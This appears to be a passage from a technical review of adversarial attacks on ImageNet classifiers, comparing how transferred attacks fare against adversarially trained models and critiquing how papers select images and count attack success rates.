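$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

Training on the worst image therefore reduces the worst-case loss. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, but the procedure works well in practice. If training uses a masked single step in place of $\delta^*$, it reduces a different quantity.

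The main obstacle to multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet was computation, because each extra step needs another pass through the network. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step images and gained nothing from them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, succeeded with 30 steps of size 1 and a budget of 16, four times the budget common in later models. They trained only on altered images. Training a ResNet-152 this way took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

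They then added denoising blocks, because they had noticed that a small alteration to the picture grows into visible noise in the network's internal features. The best version replaces the feature $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_j w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here $w$ is larger for features that resemble $x_i$, and $C(x)$ normalises the weights. The block adds a processed copy of this average to the original features, so the network can keep details that averaging would remove. Under 2,000 steps of white-box PGD at a budget of 16, accuracy was 42.6% with four of these blocks and 39.2% without them, so most of the robustness evidently came from adversarial training rather than denoising.

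Salman and colleagues trained with less compute, using three attack steps of size $2\epsilon/3$. They wanted networks that could be reused on new tasks (the "transfer" in their title), but the models also became common victims in attack research. They released ResNets of several sizes, each trained at max-norm budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and others trained under Euclidean limits, so "the Salman ResNet-50" does not identify a single model. The ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images is 73.73% when trained at 0.5/255 and 54.53% when trained at 8/255, compared with 75.80% for the standard version.

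In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the three-step attack at 4/255 but changed nearly everything else. They trained newer architectures, including Swin transformers and ConvNeXts, with stronger augmentation, softened labels and a running average of the network's parameters. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the large models trained for 300 passes over the data; Salman and colleagues' ResNets trained for 90. Swin-L, the largest Swin, correctly labels 78.7% of unaltered validation images, more than a standard ResNet-50 does.

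### White-box accuracy at 4/255

Papers that introduce a defence often test it with attacks that are too weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to give every model the same strong test. For ImageNet, the max-norm budget is 4/255. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square, is a query attack that uses no gradients, which makes it useful against models that mask theirs.

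Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly after all four attacks. It is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these designs often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

Djilani and colleagues took nine models from the leaderboard as victims:

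| Model | Training | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 197 | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXtV2 + Swin-L | mixed defence | 394 | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 198 | 58.48% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 88 | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 89 | 55.82% |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | multi-step with heavy augmentation | 23 | 48.08% |
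| WideResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 69 | 38.14% |
| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 26 | 34.96% |
| ResNet-18 | Salman and colleagues | 12 | 25.32% |

*White-box robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.*

Swin-L was first in the ranking that Djilani and colleagues used. The ranking changes as new models are added, but many of them derive from the same work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* counts seven large or medium ConvNeXts and Swins of this family, or models built on them, among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025.

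Size explains only part of the spread in the table. The ViT-S beats the ResNet-50 by 13 points despite having fewer parameters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, additions to the training raised a small Swin's robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, accounted for 5.2 of those points. Even without the additions, the Swin did much better than their ResNet-50, which reached 34.1%, so architecture probably matters more than the additions. Starting from a network trained on a larger dataset made training faster but barely raised robust accuracy, from 57.3% to 57.4% on a Swin-B.

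(Liu and colleagues report 62.3% for Swin-L, where the table has 59.56%. They used 1,000 random images, which seem to have been slightly easier than average, since the model also did a point better on them when they were unaltered.)

The denoising model does less well on this scale than its own paper might suggest. Liu and colleagues measured 41.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, almost the same as the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues had reported at four times the budget. The main reason is probably that Xie and colleagues' attacker aimed each picture at a random wrong class, while AutoAttack can use any wrong class. Getting a model to mistake one breed of terrier for another is much easier than getting it to mistake a terrier for a fire engine. A ResNet-152 that Liu and colleagues trained at 4/255 scored 46.7%, but the denoising model did better at 8/255, as one would expect from its larger training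 budget.

The table doesn't include the Inception models, but Kurakin and colleagues tested one of them, Inception-v3 adv, at 4/255. It kept 7.5% accuracy against an attack of only five steps, and AutoAttack would presumably leave less. Even the weakest model in the table, a ResNet-18, keeps 25.32%.

### Why transfer papers use the Inception models

Despite this, "adversarially trained" in a transfer paper often means the Inception models. In a typical example, *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested their attack on Inception-v3 adv, Inception-v3 ens3, Inception-v3 ens4 and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. They wrote that they were "following the common practice" and cited three earlier attack papers for it.

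The practice goes back to a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, where some teams submitted transferred attacks and others submitted defences. Tramèr and colleagues released their Inception-ResNet-v2 after it came first among 70 defences in the first round, and most of the final defences built on it. Anyone developing a transfer attack in the next year or two had good reason to test on these models, because they were public, well known and designed to resist such attacks. Later researchers probably kept using them to compare their results with earlier ones. Fang and colleagues also took their 1,000 test images from the competition.

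With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, Fang and colleagues' attack changed the predictions of standard victims 86.67% of the time and those of the four "robust models" 46.18% of the time. All four robust models belong to the Inception family and none was trained on images from multi-step attacks, so the second figure should not be read as a result about adversarial training in general. The list omits Xie and colleagues' and Salman and colleagues' models, which already existed. Fang and colleagues also describe Inception-v3 ens3 as an "ensemble of 3 IncV3 models", which makes it sound like a different kind of defence.

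Early evidence suggested that the choice of victim mattered. Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from the 2017 competition at a budget of 32 and counted an image as correct only if the model classified all five altered versions correctly. The defence that had won the competition scored 0.04%, while their multi-step ResNet-152, without denoising blocks, scored 43.1%.

### Mixed defences

Adversarial training usually costs accuracy on unaltered images, and mixed defences try to win some of it back by combining a robust model with a standard one. In the simplest form, the defender averages the two models' probabilities:

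$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\mathrm{standard}}(x) + \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{robust}}(x)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture averages the two models' probabilities. If the robust model misclassifies a picture of a cat, giving "fox" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, but the standard model gives "cat" 0.95, the average for "cat" is about 0.68 and the mixture is right. In a second case, a transferred attack makes the standard model give "fox" 0.95 and "cat" 0.02, while the robust model still gives "cat" 0.6 and "fox" 0.3. The average is then about 0.63 for "fox" and 0.31 for "cat", so the standard model's mistake makes the mixture wrong.

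The mixture in Djilani and colleagues' set combines the outputs of a standard ConvNeXtV2 and a robust Swin-L, using a nonlinear function to limit this problem. This works under AutoAttack, where the mixture has the second-highest robust accuracy of the nine models and the lowest rate of changed predictions, at 25.48%. But against several transferred attacks, including momentum, DI and variance tuning, it did worse than Salman and colleagues' much weaker ResNets. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ConvNeXtV2 is the cause, because those attacks used standard surrogates, whose weaknesses it probably shares.

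## How images are selected and errors are counted

Under AutoAttack, the mixed defence's prediction changed on 25.48% of images. Another paper might have counted wrong labels instead, or left out images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, and reported a different figure for the same model and attack. To compare rates across papers, a reader has to know which images each test used and what counted as an error.

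### Four pools of images

| Pool | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 development set | 1,000 | New photographs with hand-checked labels |
| RobustBench | 5,000 | A fixed sample of ImageNet validation images |
| TA-Bench | 5,000 | Validation images that every victim labels correctly |
| DAmageNet | 50,000 | All ImageNet validation images |

The 1,000-image set is the usual choice in transfer papers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers of the 2017 contest made it. They collected new photographs that were in no public dataset, so that entrants could not have overfitted to them. They labelled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

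If the organisers discarded photographs that their labelling classifier got wrong, at least one network classifies every remaining image correctly, and the set is probably a little easier than the validation images. *SCOOTER* rejects the set because some images have watermarks or look edited, and because all have the same width and height. It also objects that victim models may misclassify some of the unaltered images, which gives the attacker successes "for free".

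RobustBench uses the same 5,000 photographs to test every model on its leaderboard. Each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, and all nine robust accuracies in the earlier table are multiples of that. An image that a model misclassifies without any attack also counts as an error, because the definition that Croce and colleagues use requires the correct label under every permitted change to the image, including no change at all.

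Li and colleagues drew the TA-Bench images at random from those that passed their filter, and promised to publish the filenames. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization*, applied the same filter with different victim models, including three Inception models with ensemble adversarial training. The two pools are the same size and come from the same 50,000 photographs, but they don't contain exactly the same images.

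### What a filter does to the denominator

A hypothetical test has 1,000 images. Before the attack, the surrogate labels 750 correctly, the victim labels 700 correctly, and both models label 620 correctly. After the attack, the victim mislabels 560 of the 1,000.

| Images kept | Number | Victim's errors under attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56.0% |
| Those the surrogate gets right | 750 | 345 | 46.0% |
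| Those the victim gets right | 700 | 270 | 38.6% |
| Those both get right | 620 | 220 | 35.5% |

The attack, the victim and the altered files are the same in every row.

Keeping only the images that the surrogate classifies correctly leaves some of the victim's clean errors in the count, 130 in this example. People may filter this way because there seems little point in attacking an image that the surrogate already gets wrong.

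Filtering by victim removes those errors but gives each victim a different set of images. On the validation set, it would keep 61% of the images for VGG19 and 82% for NASNet-Large. VGG19 would then be tested mostly on easy images, while NASNet-Large would also be tested on many of the harder ones left out of VGG19's set.

Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly is the fairest way to compare victims, because all of them are tested on the same images and none has clean errors. However, the remaining images are easy, and each model on the list removes more. The denoising ResNeXt misclassifies 32.2% of the validation images, so adding it to a list of victims would remove up to a third of the pool for the other models. A rate measured on such a pool probably understates how often the attack would work on ordinary photographs.

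The filter also makes the image pool depend on which victim models were chosen. This is partly why Li and colleagues report accuracy under attack rather than a success rate. A success rate usually requires every victim to classify the unaltered images correctly, whereas accuracy is still meaningful for a model added later.

### Preparing and saving the images

Li and colleagues found that earlier papers often fed altered images straight into the victim model or only resized them to fit. Deployed classifiers usually preprocess images more than this. The standard routine for a ResNet-50 scales the image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. Scaling blends neighbouring pixels, and cropping removes 23% of the area, including any alterations there.

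Restoring each victim's own routine raised average accuracy on I-FGSM images at 8/255 from 86.16% to 87.79%, which reduced errors by about an eighth, from 13.84% to 12.21%. The attacker can't copy the routine without knowing the victim. Li and colleagues advise resizing the picture for the surrogate instead of cropping it. With a crop, the border would have no gradient, so the attack would leave it unaltered, and a victim whose input includes the border would receive clean pixels there.

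Image preparation can also change error rates on unaltered images. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* warns that its error rates may differ from the original ones. A mismatch in preparation could partly explain why Chen's ResNet-50 gets so many more unaltered images wrong than Mao and colleagues' does.

Wang, Ge and colleagues note that several studies test attacks on floating-point images. Saving these images to 8 bits rounds each colour value, moving it by at most 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. This hardly matters for an alteration of 16, but it erases an alteration of 0.4. Kurakin and colleagues point out that rounding can defeat attacks that look for the smallest change that works.

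Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing them, though JPG compression loses further information. As a further precaution, the competition's organisers clipped every submitted image to the permitted range.

### Three ways to count

Let $x_i$ be an unaltered image, $x_i'$ its altered version, $y_i$ the correct label and $f$ the victim. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. With $N$ images, the three scores are the error rate $E$, the rate of changed predictions $C$, and the share of correct images lost $L$:

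$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') \neq y_i], \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)]$$

$$L = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and} \ f(x_i') \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

They differ only on images that the victim gets wrong before the attack:

| Label before → after the attack | Error rate $E$ | Changed prediction $C$ | Correct images lost $L$ |
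|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | no | no | no |
| Right → wrong | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong → same wrong label | yes | no | left out |
| Wrong → another wrong label | yes | yes | left out |
| Wrong → right | no | yes | left out |

If the pool has no clean errors, all three scores are equal. In the first section's example (250 clean errors in 1,000 images, 20 new errors and 30 changed ones), $L$ is 2.7%, $E$ is 27% and $C$ is 5%.

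Papers call all three the "attack success rate". Wang, Ge and colleagues use the name for $E$, while Djilani and colleagues and Fang and colleagues use it for $C$. Liu, Gao and colleagues use it for results on their filtered pool, where the choice among the three makes no difference.

A high $E$ may have little to do with the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues report success rates of 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for momentum on their adversarially trained victim. On a standard VGG-16, the same three attacks have success rates ranging from 36.5% to 57.9%. Since attacks that differ this much on VGG-16 all score about 40% on the adversarially trained victim, most of that 40% is probably images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack.

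Djilani and colleagues chose $C$ to avoid this problem, since their victim models differ in clean accuracy, but it only partly works. A model often has low confidence in its prediction for an image it has already mislabelled, so a small change to the image can easily change the prediction. $C$ counts that as a success for the attacker, even when the new label is correct. $L$ has neither flaw, but it needs a prediction for every image before and after the attack, which few papers publish.

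### DAmageNet's adversarially trained models

Chen tested six adversarially trained models on DAmageNet. The paper gives only each model's total errors on the unaltered and altered images, so $L$ has to be worked out from those. Write $c$ for the clean error, $a$ for the share of all images that go from right to wrong, and $b$ for the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$E = c + a - b, \qquad L = \frac{a}{1-c} = \frac{E - c + b}{1 - c} \;\geq\; \frac{E - c}{1 - c}$$

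$b$ can't be calculated from the totals, but it can't be negative, so setting it to zero gives the smallest possible $L$. For the Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, error rises from 20.35% to 70.70%, so the model loses at least 50.35 of the 79.65 percentage points it had right, or 63.2%. For the denoising ResNeXt, error rises from 32.20% to 35.40%, so the model loses at least 3.20 of 67.80 points, or 4.7%.

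| Model | Clean error | Error on DAmageNet | Correct images lost, at least | The same, if a tenth of clean errors become right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 adv | 22.86% | 82.23% | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| Inception-v3 ens3 | 24.12% | 80.72% | 74.6% | 77.8% |
| Inception-v3 ens4 | 24.45% | 79.26% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 adv | 20.03% | 76.42% | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 ens | 20.35% | 70.70% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
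| Denoising ResNeXt-101 | 32.20% | 35.40% | 4.7% | 9.5% |

*The first two columns of figures are Chen's. The last two follow from them by the formula above.*

The ResNeXt's error rate under attack is 35.40%, half that of the best Inception model. Most of those errors are on images it also misclassifies without an attack, and its clean error is the highest of the six models. Of the images it classifies correctly when clean, the share it gets wrong under attack may be less than a tenth of the best Inception model's share.

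The last column is based on a guess about $b$, that the alterations correct one in ten of each model's clean errors. The ResNeXt's loss would then double, so the lower bound leaves its actual loss very uncertain. The Inception models' losses, which are 63% or more, would rise by only about three points.

A second result for the ResNeXt is hard to reconcile with the first. In the smaller tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, Chen skipped the images that the victim got wrong, so the rates there should equal $L$. The full attack scored 18.7% on the ResNeXt, four times the lower bound from DAmageNet. Both figures could reflect the same loss only if the model correctly classified the DAmageNet versions of almost three in ten of the images it gets wrong when clean, which is implausible. The two weaker attacks in that test also scored 18.0% and 18.2%, although the full attack scored much higher than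 them on most other victims. Perhaps the test actually skipped the images that the *surrogate* got wrong. The ResNeXt's errors on clean images would then have stayed in the count and set a minimum error rate of about 18%.

Chen's conclusion gives an error rate of "over 70%" for adversarially trained models. That figure holds for the five Inception models, which were all trained on images from single-step attacks. The sixth adversarially trained model, a denoising ResNeXt, is the only one trained on images from multi-step attacks. The paper's discussion of the results does specify "5 listed" and praises the ResNeXt separately, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would conclude that adversarial training in general barely helps against DAmageNet.

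Input filters did little to protect these models. JPEG compression changed the error of the five Inception models by less than a percentage point. The filter that adds random changes raised the ResNeXt's error from 35.40% to 55.53%. The filter itself probably caused the increase, because in the ResNet-50 tests the ResNeXt's error with the filter was between 44.4% and 44.6% whichever attack had made the images.

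### Sampling error and paired comparison

A pool is a sample of the photographs that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ random images, the typical deviation is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured rate of 40% is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 0.2 for 50,000. With the customary two standard errors on each side, a measured 40% on the 1,000-image NIPS 2017 set is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 43%, yet many papers report such rates to a tenth of a point.

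Chen's smaller tests can be used to check the formula. Each ran on five batches of 200 images, and the paper reports the spread between batches. For PGD images on NASNet-Large, the result was 28.4% ± 3.17 points, and the formula predicts a spread of 3.19 points for a batch of 200. That spread is for a single batch, while the average over all 1,000 images is more precise by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

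The formula accounts only for chance variation in which images are chosen. Switching to another surrogate or random seed also changes the result, often by much more, which the formula leaves out.

When two attacks run on the same images, a paired comparison can detect much smaller differences. Images on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, don't help to separate them, so only the rest matter. If $n_A$ images fall only to attack A and $n_B$ only to attack B, the difference in rates and its standard error are

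$$D = \frac{n_B - n_A}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_D = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A + n_B - \frac{(n_B - n_A)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose attack A fools a victim model on 400 of 1,000 images and attack B fools it on 430 of the same images. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 2.2, which could easily be due to chance. But if both attacks succeed on 380 images, only A succeeds on 20, and only B succeeds on 50, the standard error is 0.8 points and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

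Counting the images that both attacks fool requires results for individual images, because totals don't show the overlap. On Wang, Ge and colleagues' adversarially trained victim model, the momentum attack fools 40.6% of images and I-FGSM fools 39.7%, a difference of nine images in 1,000. If the attacks differed only on those nine images, the advantage would be real, though tiny. If momentum alone fooled 35 images and I-FGSM alone fooled 26, the difference would be noise. For DAmageNet, anyone can make the same kind of paired comparison between two models by running both on the public files.

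### Averages and worst cases

Most papers summarize their results as an average over victim models, which depends on the models included. The six adversarially trained models in Chen's test average 70.8%, so "over 70%" would have been true of the mean even with the ResNeXt included. However, five of the six are closely related Inception models, which average 77.9%. Counting them as one entry and the ResNeXt as another lowers the mean to 56.6%.

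Liu, Gao and colleagues' results are another case where including models used in the attack can distort an average. Their method crafts images on a ResNet-50 with feedback from two "pseudo-victims", a standard Inception-v3 and a standard Inception-ResNet-v2. Both are also among the nine victims in the results, marked with an asterisk. With PGD as the base attack, the method beats the best earlier one by an average of 16.5 points on those two and 6.6 points on the seven held-out victims. Averaging over all nine would give a gain of 8.8 points.

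(Their abstract also advertises a "53.41% increase" in success against the Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. The rate rose from 18.20% to 27.92%, which is 9.7 points. The 53.41% is the relative rise.)

An average can also hide a disastrous result. Kurakin and colleagues ranked the defences in the 2017 competition by average accuracy over all the attacks, and afterwards computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

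| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 ens (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages make the defences look stronger for two reasons. They include targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label and fooled the defences much less often than untargeted attacks did. The organisers also drew the distortion limit for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, so many images were distorted less than a typical transfer test allows.

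The baseline's weights were public, and the winning attack team used the network as one of its surrogates. The baseline's worst score, 1.9%, is therefore probably close to a white-box result and shouldn't count as evidence about zero-query transfer.

Attacks with similar average success rates can differ widely in their worst cases. TSAIL's attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, and the runner-up's 77.7%. Against the defence that best resisted each attack, TSAIL's succeeded 13.6% of the time and the runner-up's 34.1%. An attacker who doesn't know which model they will face might well prefer the runner-up's attack.

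"Worst" can refer to other things as well. Li and colleagues average over victims first and then report the best and worst of those averages over *surrogates*, so their worst case describes a poor choice by the attacker. Croce and colleagues' robust accuracy takes the worst case separately for each image, which can only lower the score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i] \;\leq\; \min_{k} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i]$$

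Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is the version of image $i$ that attack $k$ produces. The right-hand side is the competition's worst score. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the images, with no overlap, the competition's measure gives 70% accuracy and the image-by-image measure gives 40%. The stricter image-by-image measure suits an attacker who can try several methods on each image. It can't be computed from DAmageNet, which has only one altered version of each image.

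## What transferred attacks achieve against adversarially trained models

At a small distortion budget, images crafted on standard surrogates almost never fool a model trained on multi-step adversarial examples. The most direct evidence comes from Djilani and colleagues, who crafted images on a standard WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, and tested them on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained by Salman and colleagues. They used RobustBench's 5,000 images and ran most attacks for ten steps of 2/255.

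Nine of their attacks never query the victim. Most are already familiar: momentum, DI, Admix, and variance tuning with ordinary or look-ahead momentum. The translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient before each step. Ghost randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections, so each step attacks a slightly different network. LGV retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the intermediate versions. The universal attack (UAP) applies the same alteration to every picture.

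| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Adv. trained, 4/255 | Adv. trained, 8/255 | Adv. trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 8.9% | 25.7% | 70.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| TI | 43.6% | 66.4% | 83.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Momentum | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| Ghost | 64.5% | 83.9% | 94.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Variance tuning | 66.8% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 13.7% |
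| Variance tuning, look-ahead | 68.0% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| DI | 71.3% | 87.1% | 94.6% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 93.0% | 98.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 15.5% |

*Success rates on two ResNet-50 victims in Djilani and colleagues' tests.*

At 4/255, each attack fools the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 1% to 3% of images. LGV does hardly better than the other attacks, although it fools the standard model on about 90% of images. On the large ConvNeXt and Swin models that Liu and colleagues trained, every attack succeeds on about 1% of images or fewer.

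(The paper has two sets of results for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and they differ for nearly every attack, mostly by a little. At 16/255, for instance, the other set has momentum at 10.5% instead of 11.2% and TI at 15.6% instead of 18.0%. The largest relative difference is for LGV at 4/255, with 1.33% instead of 2.92%. One table also gives Admix 99.95% on the standard model at 4/255, which can hardly be right when the same attack reaches 98.28% at 16/255. None of this changes the picture.)

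The reported rates are probably shares of the images that the victim labels correctly before the attack, so they don't include errors on clean images. The paper's formula instead divides the number of changed predictions by the total number of images. By that formula, the momentum attack's rate of 0.63% on a ConvNeXt-B would be 31.5 of 5,000 images. The attack involves no randomness, so the half image can't come from averaging over runs, and the denominator must be smaller than 5,000.

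The comparison with the standard ResNet-50 also makes adversarial training look somewhat more effective than it is. A standard ResNet-50 is about the easiest victim one could choose for images from a WideResNet-50-2, because the two architectures are closely related. In the 2026 experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the most transferable attack from a standard ResNet-50 averaged only 14.3% on standard victims at 4/255. So part of the drop from 58% to 1.7% would probably appear with any victim less closely related to the surrogate. Adversarial training still accounts for most of the drop, because the robust ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one.

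The result also holds when the surrogate is a deeper standard network, WideResNet-101-2. With that surrogate, the momentum attack fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 51.6% of images, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 1.0%, and the adversarially trained Swin-L on 0.5%.

### What a larger budget buys

In the table, success rates on the standard model rise early and then level off near the maximum. On the adversarially trained model, they roughly double from 4/255 to 8/255 and then triple from 8/255 to 16/255. The momentum attack's success rate on the standard model is 34 times its rate on the adversarially trained model at 4/255, but only 8 times at 16/255.

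This is roughly what one would expect from the training. Liu and colleagues trained their models against changes of up to 4/255, so the training covered images altered by that much. An image altered by 16/255 can lie four times as far from the original, where the training offers no direct protection.

Much of the attacks' success at 16/255 requires no knowledge of the image. UAP, which applies the same perturbation to every image, succeeds on 9.7% of them, while the momentum attack, which computes a new perturbation for each image, succeeds on 11.2%. On the standard ResNet-50, the same two attacks are 18 points apart. Tailoring the perturbation to each image evidently helps little against this adversarially trained model, and the size of the perturbation may account for most of the momentum attack's success.

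According to an appendix, the runs in the paper's table on the number of steps used a budget of 16/255, although the general set-up gives 4/255 unless stated otherwise. In that table, the momentum attack succeeds on 10.52% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ten-step figures for this model exactly match the second of the paper's two sets of 16/255 results. Reading them as 4/255 results would overstate the attack's success rate at that budget about sixfold.

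Running an attack for more steps doesn't make up for using the wrong surrogate. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised the momentum attack's success rate only from 10.5% to 12.7%, and TI's from 15.6% to 18.7%. On the Swin-L, the extra steps gained almost nothing, and Admix fell from 5.1% to 4.4%.

Zheng and colleagues found that feature attacks such as FIA and NAA generally need a larger perturbation budget to perform well, because they are designed to disturb meaningful parts of the picture instead of adding irregular noise. A ranking of attacks at 16/255 may therefore not hold at 4/255, even against the same victim model.

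### Why size alone did not help

Djilani and colleagues ran the same attacks against nine robust models:

| Victim | Parameters (millions) | Momentum, 4/255 | DI, 4/255 | TI, 4/255 | Momentum, 16/255 | DI, 16/255 | TI, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 1.28% | 1.41% | 2.26% | 12.40% | 13.50% | 18.49% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.68% | 2.20% | 2.81% | 11.24% | 13.11% | 17.95% |
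| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 1.34% | 1.99% | 2.78% | 10.02% | 12.09% | 17.27% |
| ViT-S, convolutional first layers | 23 | 0.89% | 1.41% | 1.69% | 6.26% | 7.76% | 10.38% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.63% | 0.90% | 0.97% | 4.20% | 4.88% | 7.50% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 0.37% | 0.63% | 0.79% | 3.72% | 4.30% | 6.93% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 0.49% | 0.74% | 1.07% | 4.35% | 5.18% | 7.39% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 0.56% | 0.85% | 1.14% | 3.43% | 4.46% | 6.84% |
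| ConvNeXtV2 + Swin-L (mixed) | 394 | 2.03% | 2.65% | 1.76% | 6.23% | 7.67% | 7.52% |

*Success rates of images from a standard WideResNet-50-2.*

The first three models share a training method and differ mainly in size. At 4/255, the smallest, the ResNet-18, is the hardest to fool. This may be partly because it is tested on easier images than the others, if the rates cover only images that each model labels correctly. At 16/255 the order reverses, with the larger models ahead by one to three points.

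Doubling the size of Liu and colleagues' models had no measurable effect. The Swin-L did slightly worse than the Swin-B at 4/255, and neither ConvNeXt was consistently better than the other. These differences are tiny. On 5,000 images, the momentum attack's 0.56% and 0.37% would be 28 and 19 images.

One reason is that a model that already withstands 99% of the altered images at 4/255 has little room to improve. There is more room at 16/255, where the models differ by group, not by size. The ViT-S has fewer parameters than the ResNet-50 but loses about half as many images.

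Djilani and colleagues call heavy data augmentation the best defence against these attacks, but the comparison can't establish this because the models with heavy augmentation also have newer architectures, and several had extensive pretraining. Liu and colleagues' white-box experiments, which partly separated these factors, suggested that architecture mattered more than the additions to training.

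### The weak spot of a mixed defence

The last row of the table is the mixed defence, which combines a standard ConvNeXtV2 with the robust Swin-L. When an attack makes the standard model confidently wrong, its output can override the robust model's. At 4/255, the momentum attack succeeds against the mixed defence on 2.03% of images, the highest rate for any robust model in the set and almost four times the rate for Swin-L alone.

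The paper reports that the pattern persists at 8/255 and 16/255, but its figures only partly support this. At 8/255 the mixture is about as robust as the adversarially trained ResNets. At 16/255 it is much more robust, with the momentum attack fooling it on 6.23% of images, compared with 10% to 12% for the ResNets. At that budget the ResNets themselves are failing, while the Swin-L half of the mixture mostly resists the attack. At every budget, though, the mixture is easier to fool than the robust Swin-L alone.

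### The adversarially trained victim in the 2026 review

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested far more attacks, including several much stronger than LGV, but on a single adversarially trained victim and only at 16/255. For the victim, they cite *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), whose method trains on adversarial examples made with one gradient step from a random starting point. Using one step keeps the compute low, and the random start is meant to prevent the failures of earlier single-step training.

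The older attacks score about 40%, but the review counts every wrong label as a success. Most of that 40% probably comes from the victim model's error rate on unmodified images, which the review doesn't give.

The review's tables give a rough idea of the clean error. Dozens of attacks score between 39% and 42% on this victim, and the lowest score is 38.4%, for a trained generator called ADA. An attack could correct a few of the victim's mistakes, but so many scores probably wouldn't fall in this range unless the clean error were close to it. The table below uses 38.4% as an estimate of the clean error, and 35% to show how much the results depend on that estimate.

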